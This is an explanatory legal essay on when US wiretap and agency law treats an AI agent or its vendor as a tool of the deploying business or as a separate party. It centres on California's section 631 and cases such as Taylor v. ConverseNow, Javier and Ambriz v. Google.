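# When an AI System Counts as a Tool and When as an Independent Party

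## What depends on whether an AI system is a tool or an independent party?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks by itself, such as answering a phone or making a purchase. The business or person that deploys it usually did not build it. A vendor supplies it and often runs it on its own servers, so a second company is involved in a transaction that seems to the customer to have only two parties. The agent sometimes seems to be just equipment, like a cash register, but a vendor that has something to gain from the transaction starts to look like a participant.

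US law has no single rule for deciding whether an AI system is a tool or an independent party. Courts and scholars now apply two older bodies of law that make similar distinctions. Wiretap law separates the people in a conversation from outsiders who listen to it. Agency law determines when one person is legally responsible for what another does on their behalf.

### A telephone order

In a lawsuit filed in January 2025, Eliza Taylor alleges that she phoned a Domino's restaurant to order a delivery and gave her name, address and credit card details to an automated voice that thanked her for calling Domino's. She says she thought she was dealing with Domino's alone, but another company, ConverseNow Technologies, had redirected the call to its own servers, where its AI agent took the order and recorded the conversation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes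 these allegations in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the main ruling in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*.

ConverseNow is the vendor here, Domino's is the deployer, and Taylor is the user, meaning the person who deals with the AI agent. The roles can overlap. For example, a consumer who sends an AI agent to shop is both its user and its deployer.

Some of what ConverseNow did with such calls clearly served the restaurant. It tailored its software to Domino's ordering and phone systems, and its staff sometimes listened in to finish a complicated order. According to Taylor, ConverseNow also used the calls for its own benefit. It advertised on its website a "self-learning system" that improved with the millions of conversations it processed each month, and its privacy policy listed improving products and advertisements among its uses of information.

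This arrangement is common. According to Taylor's complaint, ConverseNow was in more than a thousand stores across 43 states. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that voice AI takes 1.1 million drive-thru orders a month at another chain, and that the number of orders needing a crew member's help has fallen by half since January.

### Was anyone else in the conversation?

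A court may have to decide whether ConverseNow was a separate party to Taylor's call (the "party question"). The question arises under section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), which forbids tapping a phone line and forbids reading or learning the contents of a message in transit without the consent of all parties. It also forbids using information obtained in those ways, or helping someone else do any of these things.

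Participants in a conversation are exempt. In *Rogers v. Ulrich*, a 1975 California appeal decision, the defendant had taped his own phone call. The judges saw no violation, because a speaker always knows that the other side is listening and "only a third party can listen secretly to a private conversation." Ten years later, in *Ribas v. Clark*, the California Supreme Court let a claim go forward against a defendant who had listened in on a call between a man and his former wife, since the former wife's request to listen did not make the defendant a participant.

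A vendor like ConverseNow resembles the tape recorder in some ways and the invited listener in others. Courts disagree about how to choose between these comparisons. The judge in Taylor's case asked whether the vendor was capable of using the call for its own purposes.

### Whose act was it?

Now suppose the AI agent tells a caller with a nut allergy that a sauce contains no nuts, but it does. The caller falls ill and seeks compensation. The court must decide whose conduct the false assurance was, and it turns to agency law to answer this attribution question. Whether ConverseNow was listening for its own ends hardly matters to the claim.

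The standard definitions of agency are in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow although no legislature enacted it. An agency relationship begins when one person, the principal, indicates that another person shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other person, the legal agent, agrees. A lawyer who acts for a client is a legal agent, for example. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) adds that the relationship matters to outsiders because the legal agent has power to affect the principal's legal relations, for instance by making a contract that binds the principal. The term "legal agent" describes a relationship between persons, unlike "AI agent", which describes a kind of software.

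Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed. Under the Restatement, an employer is vicariously liable for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of the job. The Restatement defines an employee (a "servant" in older cases) as a legal agent whose principal has the right to control the manner and means of the work. An independent contractor agrees to deliver a result and keeps control over how to reach it. Some legal agents are independent contractors too, as a California appeal court pointed out in *Jackson v. AEG Live* (2015), quoted in the state's model jury instructions (Justia, *CACI No. 3705. Existence of “Agency” Relationship Disputed*). Nobody can be both an employee and an independent contractor in the same work.

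Whether Domino's is liable for the false assurance about the sauce therefore depends on how a court classifies the AI agent or its vendor. If the AI agent is an instrumentality, a thing through which Domino's acts, the assurance is Domino's own statement, just as if the restaurant had printed it on the menu. If a court treats the AI agent or its vendor like a servant, Domino's is liable for another party's wrong. If the vendor is an independent contractor, the wrong is in principle the vendor's, and Domino's may escape liability unless it was itself at fault.

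The party question and the attribution question can have different answers for the same call. ConverseNow might be a third party to the conversation because it could exploit the recording, while Domino's is still responsible for what the AI agent told the caller. A vendor that stores recordings but never uses them might not be a third party under wiretap law, yet still be an independent contractor liable for its own careless programming.

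### The company behind the system

Present law leaves almost no room for treating an AI agent as the independent party, however autonomous it is. The Restatement's definition requires a "person" on each side, a term that in law includes companies and human beings but not software. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to keep to this view, partly because an AI agent cannot pay damages or appear in court.

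In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to request it before the flight, and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. Had the argument succeeded, Moffatt's claim would have been against the chatbot, which had no money to pay him. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on such defenses, describes the case and gives no example of a defendant who had won with this type of argument.

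The bill took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the enacted text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not use the defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Business groups had worried that courts would read the bill as a ban on any evidence about an AI system's role, but the final wording expressly allows evidence on causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of others. In the sauce example, Domino's could still blame ConverseNow, but not the AI agent.

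For these reasons, a claim that an AI system is an "independent party" nearly always means that a company behind it is one.

### Consent, defendants and money

Whether an AI vendor counts as a third party determines whose consent a business needs. If ConverseNow is an extension of Domino's, the call has two parties, each of whom knows about the other, and the vendor's listening does not violate section 631. If ConverseNow is a third party, the caller must have consented to its presence, and a general warning may not be enough. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a suit by a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached a vendor's AI agent. She heard a notice that the call "will be recorded," but argues in her complaint that it did not tell callers that an outside AI company keeps the conversation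 to improve its models.

California law is stricter here than federal law. The federal Wiretap Act generally permits interception if one party consents, so a restaurant's agreement with its vendor would usually be enough, unless the purpose of the interception is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. Under California's section 631, the restaurant cannot consent on the caller's behalf.

The same classification determines whom a plaintiff can sue. If the vendor is a third party, the plaintiff can sue it directly, and can also sue the deployer that hired it, because section 631 reaches anyone who "aids, agrees with, employs, or conspires with" the wrongdoer. Plaintiffs have tried both approaches. Bloomberg Law's *Consumer Drops Domino's Suit Over Use of Phone Calls to Train AI* (2025) reports that Daniel Padilla sued Domino's and ConverseNow together in October 2024 and withdrew the case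 on January 29, 2025. Taylor sued ConverseNow alone the next day. She sought statutory damages, which are sums set by the statute, for herself and a proposed class of other callers, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025). If the vendor is only an extension of the restaurant, both claims fail, because the vendor has committed no violation that the deployer could have aided.

Who pays for an AI system's mistake depends on how the law classifies the system. California holds everyone responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, so if an AI agent is merely a tool, its deployer pays if the deployer was careless, perhaps in testing or supervising the system. Classifying the agent as a servant is harsher on the deployer, because an employer pays for an employee's wrong on the job even if the employer took every precaution. The textbook publisher Lumen Learning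 explains that this vicarious liability applies mainly to employment, not to every agency relationship. Deployers therefore have reason to describe their vendors as independent contractors.

Vicarious liability makes an employer or principal liable in addition to the person who did the wrong. Under California's model jury instruction, *California Jury Instruction CACI 3700 Introduction to Vicarious Responsibility*, employees and legal agents are always responsible for their own wrongful conduct, whether or not the employer or principal is liable too. The victim can therefore sue both, but when an AI agent takes the place of the human employee or legal agent, the victim can sue only the companies. Vendors and deployers often agree by contract which of them will bear such losses, but Frankfurt Kurnit's lawyers note that those agreements do not bind consumers. An injured consumer can sue either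 company and leave the two to divide the loss between them.

### How far a ruling goes

Many court decisions on AI vendors come early in litigation and establish less than a quick reading suggests. A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff says what happened and which laws the defendant broke. Everything in the complaint is an allegation, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Glossary of Terms* defines as a statement of claimed fact that has not been proved.

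The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The allegations must make it plausible, not just possible, that the defendant broke the law, but the plaintiff does not have to produce evidence at this stage. If the judge denies the motion, the case moves to discovery, in which each side obtains documents and testimony from the other.

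After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, which the judge decides by examining the evidence. Under the federal rule (Justia, *Rule 56. Summary Judgment*), a party wins if there is no genuine dispute about any material fact and the law entitles that party to judgment. If the evidence leaves a real dispute about a fact that matters, the case can go to trial.

In August 2025 Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied ConverseNow's motion to dismiss Taylor's case and treated the company as a third party to the call. She relied on the complaint's account of ConverseNow's website and privacy policy, which she had to accept as true at that stage. The company agreed to settle in June 2026 (MLex, *ConverseNow settles proposed privacy class action in US over AI agents*, 2026). The order shows that a vendor that uses callers' conversations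 to improve its product can be a third party under section 631, but no court decided whether ConverseNow had used Taylor's call that way.

### Features that make the line harder to draw

A tape recorder does nothing with a conversation except keep it. Three features of AI agents weaken the comparison.

Persistent memory is information that an AI agent keeps from one session and uses in later ones. Three callers in Illinois have alleged that ConverseNow and Domino's did something close to this by using voiceprints to recognize particular customers and make it easier to sell to them again, according to *Domino's Illegally Captures Illinois Customers' Voiceprints During Calls, Class Action Says*.

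In vendor-side training, a vendor uses data from its clients' deployments to improve its own models or products. Taylor's complaint centers on this practice.

An AI agent may pursue objectives that its deployer did not choose. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer that uses instructions the shopper never sees to make a shopping agent favor retailers who share revenue with the developer. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls a developer with this kind of hidden influence a "shadow principal."

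## When does wiretap law treat a software vendor as a third party?

California's legislature adopted CIPA in 1967, when listening in on a conversation usually required a person or a machine attached to a telephone line. The legislature said it was concerned about "the development of new devices and techniques" for eavesdropping, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026). Courts now have to apply the law to companies whose software runs inside another business's phone system or website.

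### The statute

Section 631 of California's Penal Code separately prohibits tapping a line, reading a message without the consent of all parties, using the information obtained, and aiding any of these acts. The prohibition on reading also covers attempts to learn a message's contents, and it applies while the message is in transit or while someone is sending or receiving it in California.

Courts have held that the tapping clause does not cover internet communications, so lawsuits over websites mostly rely on the reading clause. For a claim under the use clause, a plaintiff must first prove tapping or reading, as Judge Illston explained in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*.

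A violation is a crime, punishable for a first offense by a fine of up to $2,500 or imprisonment. An injured person may also sue under California's *Penal Code § 637.2* for $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater, even if they suffered no actual damages. A class action over a thousand unlawful interceptions could therefore cost a vendor $5 million.

California's Senate Bill 690, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, ends only private suits over the online use of pen registers and trap-and-trace devices, according to WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026). Those tools record addressing information, such as the number dialed, but not the contents of a message. An early version of the bill would have narrowed CIPA much further by exempting some activities with a "commercial business purpose." The final version left Section 631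 unchanged, and the law firm Jones Day, in *Legislature and Appellate Court Bring Clarity to California Invasion of Privacy Act* (2026), expected plaintiffs to turn to that section.

### A tape recorder and a friend on the line

Section 631 does not expressly exempt the people in a conversation. The exemption comes from the California Court of Appeal's *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975). Robert Ulrich, San Jose's public information officer, had phoned Harold Rogers, a city council candidate, about his group's use of the council chambers. Rogers grew angry and threatened to have Ulrich removed from his job. Ulrich then plugged a recorder into a jack on his telephone and taped the rest of the call without telling Rogers. He later played the tape to the vice mayor and to a visitor at his home.

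The court gave two reasons why Ulrich's recording was not wiretapping. First, a participant's recorder takes down a message as it arrives and does not intercept it in transit. Second, the legislature said it was targeting eavesdropping, which the judges, using a dictionary, took to mean listening secretly, and Ulrich had not done that. The result was the same even though Rogers did not know about the recorder and Ulrich shared the tape with people outside the conversation.

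Secret taping can still be unlawful under section 632, a separate provision on confidential conversations. In *Warden v. Kahn* (1979), the California Court of Appeal let a lawyer sue a client under section 632 for allegedly taping their calls, but rejected his claim under section 631.

In the Supreme Court of California's *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), Richard Ribas's former wife had come to doubt their property settlement. She phoned him from Joan Clark's place of business and asked Clark to listen on an extension. Clark later testified at an arbitration hearing that she had heard Ribas admit to keeping his wife from getting a lawyer during the divorce.

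The judges accepted that anyone who confides in another person risks having their words repeated. But they saw a substantial difference between that and letting an "unannounced second auditor" listen directly, because the speaker then loses control over who hears the words firsthand. Whether Clark had violated section 631 did not depend on how she later used the information. Her testimony was privileged, so Ribas could not recover for any harm it did him. He could still seek the statutory award, then $3,000, because his right to it arose when the violation occurred.

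The court added that the second auditor could be "a person or mechanical device," drawing on a passage in *Warden* about a participant's own tape recorder. That passage helped explain why section 632 forbids secret taping. The *Warden* court also held that section 631 does not forbid a participant's secret taping, and a footnote in *Ribas* approves *Rogers* on this point. So a device can be a second auditor under section 631, but a participant's own recorder is not one. Read alone, the court's phrase seems to cover an AI agent that listens to a call, but courts still need a way to tell whose device the agent is.

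### From telephones to websites

Around 2020, plaintiffs' lawyers began to argue that software on a website can wiretap its visitors. As the law firm Klinedinst summarizes the theory in *California May Be An Opt In State* (2026), whatever a visitor types or clicks is a communication with the website, so an outside tool that captures it in real time without consent is an unlawful wiretap. Many of the suits concern session replay software, which records keystrokes, mouse clicks and scrolling so the website's owner can watch a visit like a video.

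Two early cases involved companies that allegedly wanted the data for themselves. Judge Laurel Beeler of the Northern District of California describes both in *Graham v. Noom, Inc.* (2021). In *Revitch v. New Moosejaw* (2019), the data broker NaviStone had code on the website of Moosejaw, an outdoor gear retailer. According to the complaint, NaviStone captured visitors' activity, identified them and built marketing databases from the results. NaviStone argued that it was a party to the communications because the signals reached it directly. Judge Vince Chhabria replied that a person who listens at a door is still an eavesdropper, even though the sound waves reach his ears directly.

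The other case was *In re Facebook Internet Tracking Litigation* (2020). Facebook had allegedly used plug-ins on other companies' websites to track its users even when they were signed out, and sold the data to advertisers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, declined to hold as a matter of law that Facebook was a party to those communications.

Most vendors can at least claim to work only for the website, and trial judges have had little guidance about them. A privacy lawyer told Bloomberg Government that California's Court of Appeal had not yet addressed how CIPA applies to online technologies (*Privacy Suits Under California Wiretap Law Stand on Shaky Ground*). The court issued a tentative ruling in *Variety Media v. Superior Court* in August 2026, but it concerns pen registers.

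The Ninth Circuit came closer in June 2025, when it ruled for Papa John's in a suit over session replay on its website. The plaintiff had argued that a broad exemption for parties would turn California's all-party consent rule into a one-party rule (Stiehl, Canter and Ferver, 2025, *Appellate Guidance Needed On California Chatbot Litigation*). The court instead relied on *Rogers* and held that a party cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation (Crowell & Moring, *Ninth Circuit Affirms that CIPA Only Applies to Third-Party Eavesdropping*). The decision is an unpublished memorandum, according to the National Law Review, so it is not binding precedent. It addressed Papa John's own liability and did not decide whether the vendor was a third party.

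Federal trial judges have developed three tests, all of which would treat NaviStone as a third party. The tests differ on a vendor that keeps recordings on its own servers and uses them only for its client. Under the extension test, that vendor is a tool. Under the capability test, it is a third party if it could use the recordings for something else. Under the separate-entity test, it is a third party simply because it is another company.

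### The extension test

The extension test comes from Judge Beeler's decision in *Graham*. Noom, which offers a weight-loss program through a web application, used session replay software from a vendor called FullStory. Two visitors sued both companies, alleging that the software captured what people entered in Noom's forms, including their height, weight, diet and some medical information, even if they never completed the forms. FullStory stored the recordings on its servers, where Noom could review them.

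Judge Beeler dismissed the wiretapping claim but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it. She reasoned that NaviStone and Facebook had mined data from other companies' websites and sold it, but the plaintiffs did not allege that FullStory had itself used the data. FullStory supplied a tool that let Noom analyze its own data, much like the recorder in *Rogers*, and was therefore "an extension of Noom." Since FullStory had done nothing unlawful, Noom could not have aided a violation. She also held that section 631 protects only the contents of a communication, which ruled out claims over IP addresses, locations or browser types.

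An advantage of this test is that it treats a business the same whether it writes its own recording software or rents it. If Noom's engineers had built the replay tool, the visitors would have had no claim under section 631. They seem to lose no more privacy when FullStory supplies the tool, if only Noom uses the data.

But the test is hard to reconcile with *Ribas*. Clark listened because the wife asked her to, and the only use she is known to have made of the call was to testify about it in the wife's case. A court that asked whose purposes she served might well have called her an extension of the wife. The Supreme Court of California also suggested that section 631 would apply to an employer who got around the ban on secret taping by asking a secretary to transcribe a call on an extension phone, even though the secretary works entirely for the employer.

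A defender of the extension test could reply that Clark and the secretary are human listeners, who understand and remember what they hear, while software that only stores data is closer to Ulrich's recorder. This reply is weaker when the software also interprets the conversation.

### The separate-entity test

Later in 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California reached the opposite conclusion about the same vendor's software. In *Saleh v. Nike, Inc.* (2021), Burhaan Saleh alleged that FullStory had recorded his clicks, keystrokes and payment card details when he bought something on Nike's website. The software sent its recordings to FullStory's servers every few seconds. The court held that FullStory did not become a party to the communication just by recording and transmitting it for Nike. Saleh did not have to show that FullStory wanted the data for itself.

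The court allowed Saleh's claim that Nike had aided a wiretap to proceed, but dismissed his claims against FullStory, with permission to amend, because he had not shown that the company aimed its conduct at California. A business can thus be sued for hiring a vendor even when the court lacks jurisdiction over that vendor.

The separate-entity test is the easiest to apply, since a court only has to check whether the vendor is a different company. It also fits *Ribas*, where it was enough that Clark was an outsider who had listened secretly. Section 631 gives the test some support too, because it exempts telephone companies when they act to operate their own services. The legislature would hardly have needed this exemption if every service provider were automatically an extension of its customer. But a telephone company serves both ends of a call, so perhaps the drafters were only being careful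 about a special case.

The drawback of the separate-entity approach is that it treats ordinary outsourcing as eavesdropping. If a restaurant rented a server for its voicemail, the server company would count as a third party even if nobody there could open the files. Judge Illston mentioned the approach in a footnote to the *Taylor* order and found it "less helpful."

### The capability test

*Yoon v. Lululemon* (2021) helped lead to a position between the other two. The clothing company used Quantum Metric's session replay software, which captured keystrokes, clicks, browsing history, shipping information and IP addresses, according to Klinedinst. The court asked whether Quantum Metric was a tape recorder in Lululemon's hands or an eavesdropper outside the door. It let the claim go ahead because the plaintiff alleged that Quantum Metric "captures, stores, and interprets" her data in real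 time, which is more than a tape recorder ordinarily does.

That reasoning concerns what the software does with the data, not whom it benefits. Software could interpret every keystroke solely for Lululemon.

In January 2023, Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Javier v. Assurance IQ, LLC* that whether a vendor is a third party depends on whether it could use the data it records for other purposes. Florentino Javier visited Assurance's website in January 2019 to get a life insurance quote and answered questions about his family and health. A vendor called ActiveProspect recorded the visit with TrustedForm, a product that helps businesses document consumers' consent, for instance to telemarketing calls. ActiveProspect kept the recording on its own servers.

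The two companies asked Judge Breyer to follow *Graham* and treat ActiveProspect as an extension of Assurance. He saw two problems. First, the use clause already penalizes anyone who uses intercepted information. Holding a vendor liable under the reading clause only if it used what it read would add a condition that clause does not contain and make the use clause redundant. Second, the judges in *Ribas* had stressed the speaker's right to control who hears him firsthand, and had not considered what Clark intended or what she did with the information.

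Judge Breyer saw only two ways a vendor like ActiveProspect could avoid being a second auditor. It might be incapable of using its record for any purpose except the client's, like a tape recorder, or such services might be so common on the internet that the vendor is effectively part of the communication between visitor and website. Neither helped ActiveProspect at that stage. Javier alleged that it could use the data for other purposes, which Judge Breyer considered sufficient even without an allegation that it had done so. Javier also said that he had not known of the vendor, which the judge had to accept as true.

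The companies warned that websites would have to disclose every outside tool or build their own. Judge Breyer answered that websites regularly ask visitors for consent, for example to cookies. Under section 631, he wrote, "it has always mattered who is holding the tape recorder," so he agreed that Javier would have had no claim if Assurance had written the software itself.

Judge Breyer still dismissed Javier's claim as too late, with permission to amend it. CIPA claims have a one-year time limit, and Javier sued in April 2020, fifteen months after his visit. He said he had learned of the recording only that month, but Breyer held that he should have investigated sooner, since he had assumed that Assurance was collecting his information and its privacy policy mentioned outside vendors.

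The passage on third parties therefore did not decide the case, and it would not have bound other trial judges even if it had. In *Williams v. DDR Media*, the court called it "a close question" whether the software vendor was more like a tape recorder or a secret listener (the law firm Severson & Werson reproduces the order). Still, a growing number of judges, including Judge Illston in Taylor's case, have adopted the capability test.

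### Do the arguments support a capability rule?

Judge Breyer's argument from the use clause is weaker than it first appears. Under the extension test, an ordinary eavesdropper still violates the reading clause by listening, even if he does nothing with what he hears. Purpose matters only for a vendor that claims to have been a participant's tool. The use clause might also cover people who intercepted nothing themselves, such as someone who publishes another person's unlawful recording, because it refers to "any information so obtained" without specifying by whom. Judge Illston, however, described the clause as applying to a party that first taps or reads and then uses the information.

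If a vendor becomes a third party only by using the data, every vendor that violates the reading clause also violates the use clause. The capability test keeps the clauses distinct. Judge Illston explained that a vendor that could use a call for an outside purpose may be liable for tapping or reading, and may also be liable under the use clause if it actually uses the information. But section 631 does not mention capability either, so this test also depends on an unwritten condition.

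The argument from *Ribas* is stronger because it rests on a decision of the state's highest court, but it may count against more than the extension test. The judges did not ask what Clark intended to do with the call or what she was capable of doing with it. If the failure to ask about her intentions counts against the extension test, the failure to ask about her capabilities also counts against the capability test, and the separate-entity test fits the decision best. Judge Breyer needed the capability condition for another reason, to explain why the recorder in *Rogers* was lawful.

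His exception for very common services has less support. Section 631 requires the consent of all parties, and a practice can be common in an industry without its customers knowing about it. Taylor did not know about ConverseNow, although many restaurants used it. If customers did come to expect an outside company on the line, it would be simpler to say that they had consented. Courts already consider consent separately. In *Javier*, Judge Breyer rejected the implied consent defense because Javier had at most agreed to let Assurance collect his data.

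The tape recorder comparison is the main support for a capability rule, but *Rogers* does not quite support it. Judge Breyer pointed out that a tape recorder cannot independently divulge a recording for anyone's purposes but its owner's. The judges in *Rogers* relied instead on the fact that Ulrich was in the conversation, and they would presumably have reached the same result if his machine could have transcribed the call and mailed it to a newspaper.

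Ulrich had the only tape of his call. The manufacturer of his recorder could not play it back, whereas FullStory and ActiveProspect kept their clients' recordings on their own servers. A vendor that can open such recordings is somewhat like Clark, because an outsider can learn what the speaker meant for one listener, while a vendor that cannot open them is more like the recorder's manufacturer. This difference is a good reason to ask about a vendor's access to the conversation, but it does not explain why the vendor must also be able to use the conversation for its own purposes.

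A vendor's access to messages may not be enough on its own for liability, since the reading clause requires someone to read a message or attempt to. Stiehl and colleagues report that Judge Breyer himself ruled for the insurer Prudential in April 2025 because the plaintiff had not shown that Prudential's chatbot vendor read messages in transit. The shoe company Converse later won in the Ninth Circuit partly because there was no proof that its vendor had read or tried to read any messages, according to Fisher Phillips' *Federal Appeals Court Hands Out Win in Website Chat Wiretap Case*.

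## How have courts applied the capability test to AI products?

Since 2023, federal judges have applied the capability test to products that answer phones, transcribe chats and recognize callers by voice. They have usually let a case go ahead if the plaintiffs pointed to something, often the vendor's own website, suggesting that the vendor could learn from their conversations.

These rulings came on motions to dismiss, so they rest on allegations. No judge found that a vendor had trained an AI model on anyone's conversation.

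### One chat product, two complaints

Pearl Magpayo and Patrick Yockey together sued the software company Salesforce over Chat, a product that lets customers type messages to a company's staff through the company's website. The messages pass through Salesforce's servers, which produce a live transcript, and staff can see what a customer is typing before the customer presses send. Magpayo had used Chat on the website of the health provider Kaiser Permanente to discuss her insurance and medical information. Yockey had used it to ask the pharmacy chain Rite Aid about his prescriptions.

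In *Yockey v. Salesforce, Inc.* (2023), Judge Jon Tigar of the Northern District of California adopted the capability test and dismissed the section 631 claim, with permission to amend. The plaintiffs had alleged that Salesforce received, routed and transcribed the messages. Judge Tigar found that these allegations did not suggest Salesforce could use the messages for any purpose except passing them to Kaiser, so he compared Chat to the tape recorder in *Rogers*.

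In *Yockey v. Salesforce, Inc.* (2024), Judge Tigar let the claim proceed after the plaintiffs added the allegation that Salesforce sent the chats to its Einstein data platform to "train the AI models that form the basis of some of its services."

The judge, the product and the legal test were the same both times, so the allegation about training seems to have made the difference. But Judge Tigar did not have to decide whether that allegation was enough, because Salesforce conceded that the plaintiffs had now alleged the necessary capability, though it disputed their account of its tools. Salesforce argued instead that nobody could read a chat until it reached Salesforce's servers, when it was no longer in transit. Judge Tigar replied that a message is in transit until it reaches the intended recipient, which here was Kaiser or Rite Aid.

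A suit over Chat on American Honda's website, *Balletto v. American Honda*, had the same outcome before another judge. The court dismissed it in October 2023, when the complaint described only live transcripts, and allowed it to proceed in February 2024 after the plaintiff added the Einstein allegation. In both cases the plaintiffs alleged that Salesforce could use the chats to improve its products, develop new ones and analyze communications. Eliza Taylor's lawyers later alleged nearly the same uses against ConverseNow, so plaintiffs' lawyers have apparently learned which allegations satisfy the test.

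### Complaints that failed

To meet the capability test, a plaintiff must do more than assert that a vendor exploits its clients' data. In *Cody v. Ring* (2024), the plaintiff alleged that the company behind a website's chat software harvested the transcripts. The court applied the test but found the allegations too "generalized and vague."

Other complaints failed because the plaintiffs described a vendor that worked only for its client. Judge Illston cited several of these cases in her *Taylor* order, including *Byars v. Hot Topic* (2023), another suit over online chat. The plaintiffs in *Byars* had not alleged that the chat vendor used the data for anything except the client's benefit.

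*Williams v. What If Holdings* (2022) concerned the same ActiveProspect software that Judge Breyer considered two weeks later in *Javier*. The *Williams* court followed *Graham* and dismissed the claim because the plaintiff had not alleged that ActiveProspect did anything with the data except store it. Judge Breyer thought it was enough that ActiveProspect could use the data. Much of this disagreement comes from the different legal tests the courts applied, unlike in *Yockey*, where the complaint changed and the test stayed the same.

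How much detail a plaintiff must plead is less settled. In *Turner v. Nuance Communications, Inc.*, a Northern District of California court quoted an earlier ruling that plaintiffs need not describe a vendor's capabilities "with great particularity," because that would demand too much. They must still allege some facts beyond a bare conclusion. This is a sensible compromise, because a caller cannot inspect a vendor's servers before suing. Judges must still decide which facts support an inference that the vendor could use the data for itself.

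### Evidence from the product

In *Turner*, the court drew that inference mainly from how the product worked. Nuance sold banks and other businesses Gatekeeper, a system that identifies callers by voice. Three Chase bank customers alleged that when they phoned customer support, Gatekeeper recorded them, created a "voice print" of each caller and added it to a database. Nuance advertised software that used deep neural networks to assess fraud risk. The plaintiffs also alleged that Nuance kept the voice prints for a long time and had a watchlist of known fraudsters.

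Nuance said it acted for Chase. In May 2024 the court nonetheless treated it as a third party, reasoning that Nuance could at least use the voice prints to make its authentication software more accurate for purposes beyond Chase's.

That inference is plausible, but it would cover many vendors, because nearly any company that keeps recordings could study them to improve its product. In 2023, Judge Tigar had refused to draw a similar inference from Salesforce's live transcripts. Perhaps the cases differ because Nuance allegedly built a lasting database and compared new callers against it, while the first complaint against Salesforce described little more than making transcripts and passing them on.

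The *Turner* court also read the use clause of section 631 broadly. Nuance argued that it had not "used" the recordings because it only helped Chase detect fraud. The court answered that the clause covers use "for any purpose," including a purpose that benefits only the client. On this reading, a vendor that counts as a third party because of its capabilities may violate the use clause just by providing its ordinary service.

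*Tate v. VITAS Healthcare* (E.D. Cal. 2025) rests on a similar inference. The software listened to calls and produced data about why people called and whether the call resolved the matter. According to Judge Illston's summary of the ruling, the court held that the vendor was capable of using this data to improve its product.

### Evidence from terms of service

A vendor's contracts can provide more direct evidence of capability. Andrea Gladstone phoned her bank, Capital One, which used Amazon Connect to record and analyze calls. Under its service terms, Amazon could use the content to develop and improve its own machine-learning technologies. In July 2024 Judge Tana Lin of the Western District of Washington let Gladstone's claim under the California law proceed, noting that there was "no evidence" that Amazon Connect was incapable of using the data for another purpose. Neither side had to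 produce evidence at that stage, so Lin came close to presuming that an AI vendor has the capability unless it shows otherwise.

Google's terms in *Ambriz* were more restrictive. Google's call-center product, Cloud Contact Center AI, can talk to callers itself. It can also transcribe a human representative's call as it happens and suggest replies. Google called its software "the modern equivalent of a tape recorder," according to MediaPost's *Google Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*.

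In *Ambriz v. Google, LLC* (2024), Judge Rita Lin dismissed Misael Ambriz's first complaint, which concerned a call to Verizon. She relied on section 631's exemption for telephone companies, which also covers their legal agents. Ambriz had alleged that Google's product spoke to Verizon's customers on Verizon's behalf and that callers would reasonably take it for Verizon's own. Judge Lin concluded that Google had acted as Verizon's legal agent in helping it run its customer service. She doubted that he could fix the complaint but allowed him to try.

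On February 10, 2025, Judge Lin allowed the amended case against Google to proceed. It covered calls to Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot as well as Verizon. Google's terms allowed it to use data from customer service calls for its own purposes if its business client gave permission. Judge Lin found that this supported "a plausible inference that Google has the technological capability" to use the data, according to FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the "Technological Capability" to Violate California's Privacy Laws*. Google had argued that it did not train on calls without its clients' permission, and that the plaintiffs did not allege such training. Judge Lin held that capability was enough, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025).

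Judge Lin's inference about the technology is reasonable, since Google would have little reason to ask clients for permission to use the data if its systems could not use it. But the contract term requiring that permission also suggests that Google was not free to use the calls without it. Judge Lin considered what Google's technology could do, and the contractual limit did not change the result.

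Google also argued that the plaintiffs had accused its software, which is not a "person" under section 631. Judge Lin quickly rejected this argument because Google is legally a person and had acted through its technology, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025). A vendor therefore cannot avoid a wiretap claim by treating its AI agent as a separate actor, however independently the agent handles a call.

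### Evidence from websites and privacy policies

Taylor's lawyers had more material to support their case against ConverseNow than Ambriz's lawyers had against Google. Judge Illston could rely on ConverseNow's public statements that it used calls to improve its products. According to the complaint, the staff who helped with complicated orders were also teaching the system to handle similar ones.

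ConverseNow argued that it could not have intercepted Taylor's call because the call came to its own servers, which made it a party to the conversation. Judge Illston disagreed because Taylor had phoned Domino's and thought she was still talking to Domino's after the call had gone elsewhere. This reasoning is persuasive about what Taylor expected, but it leaves unclear how to separate the software from Domino's. By Taylor's account, no Domino's employee spoke to her, so the restaurant took part in the call only through ConverseNow's software. If her allegations are true, ConverseNow also used that software to listen for its own purposes.

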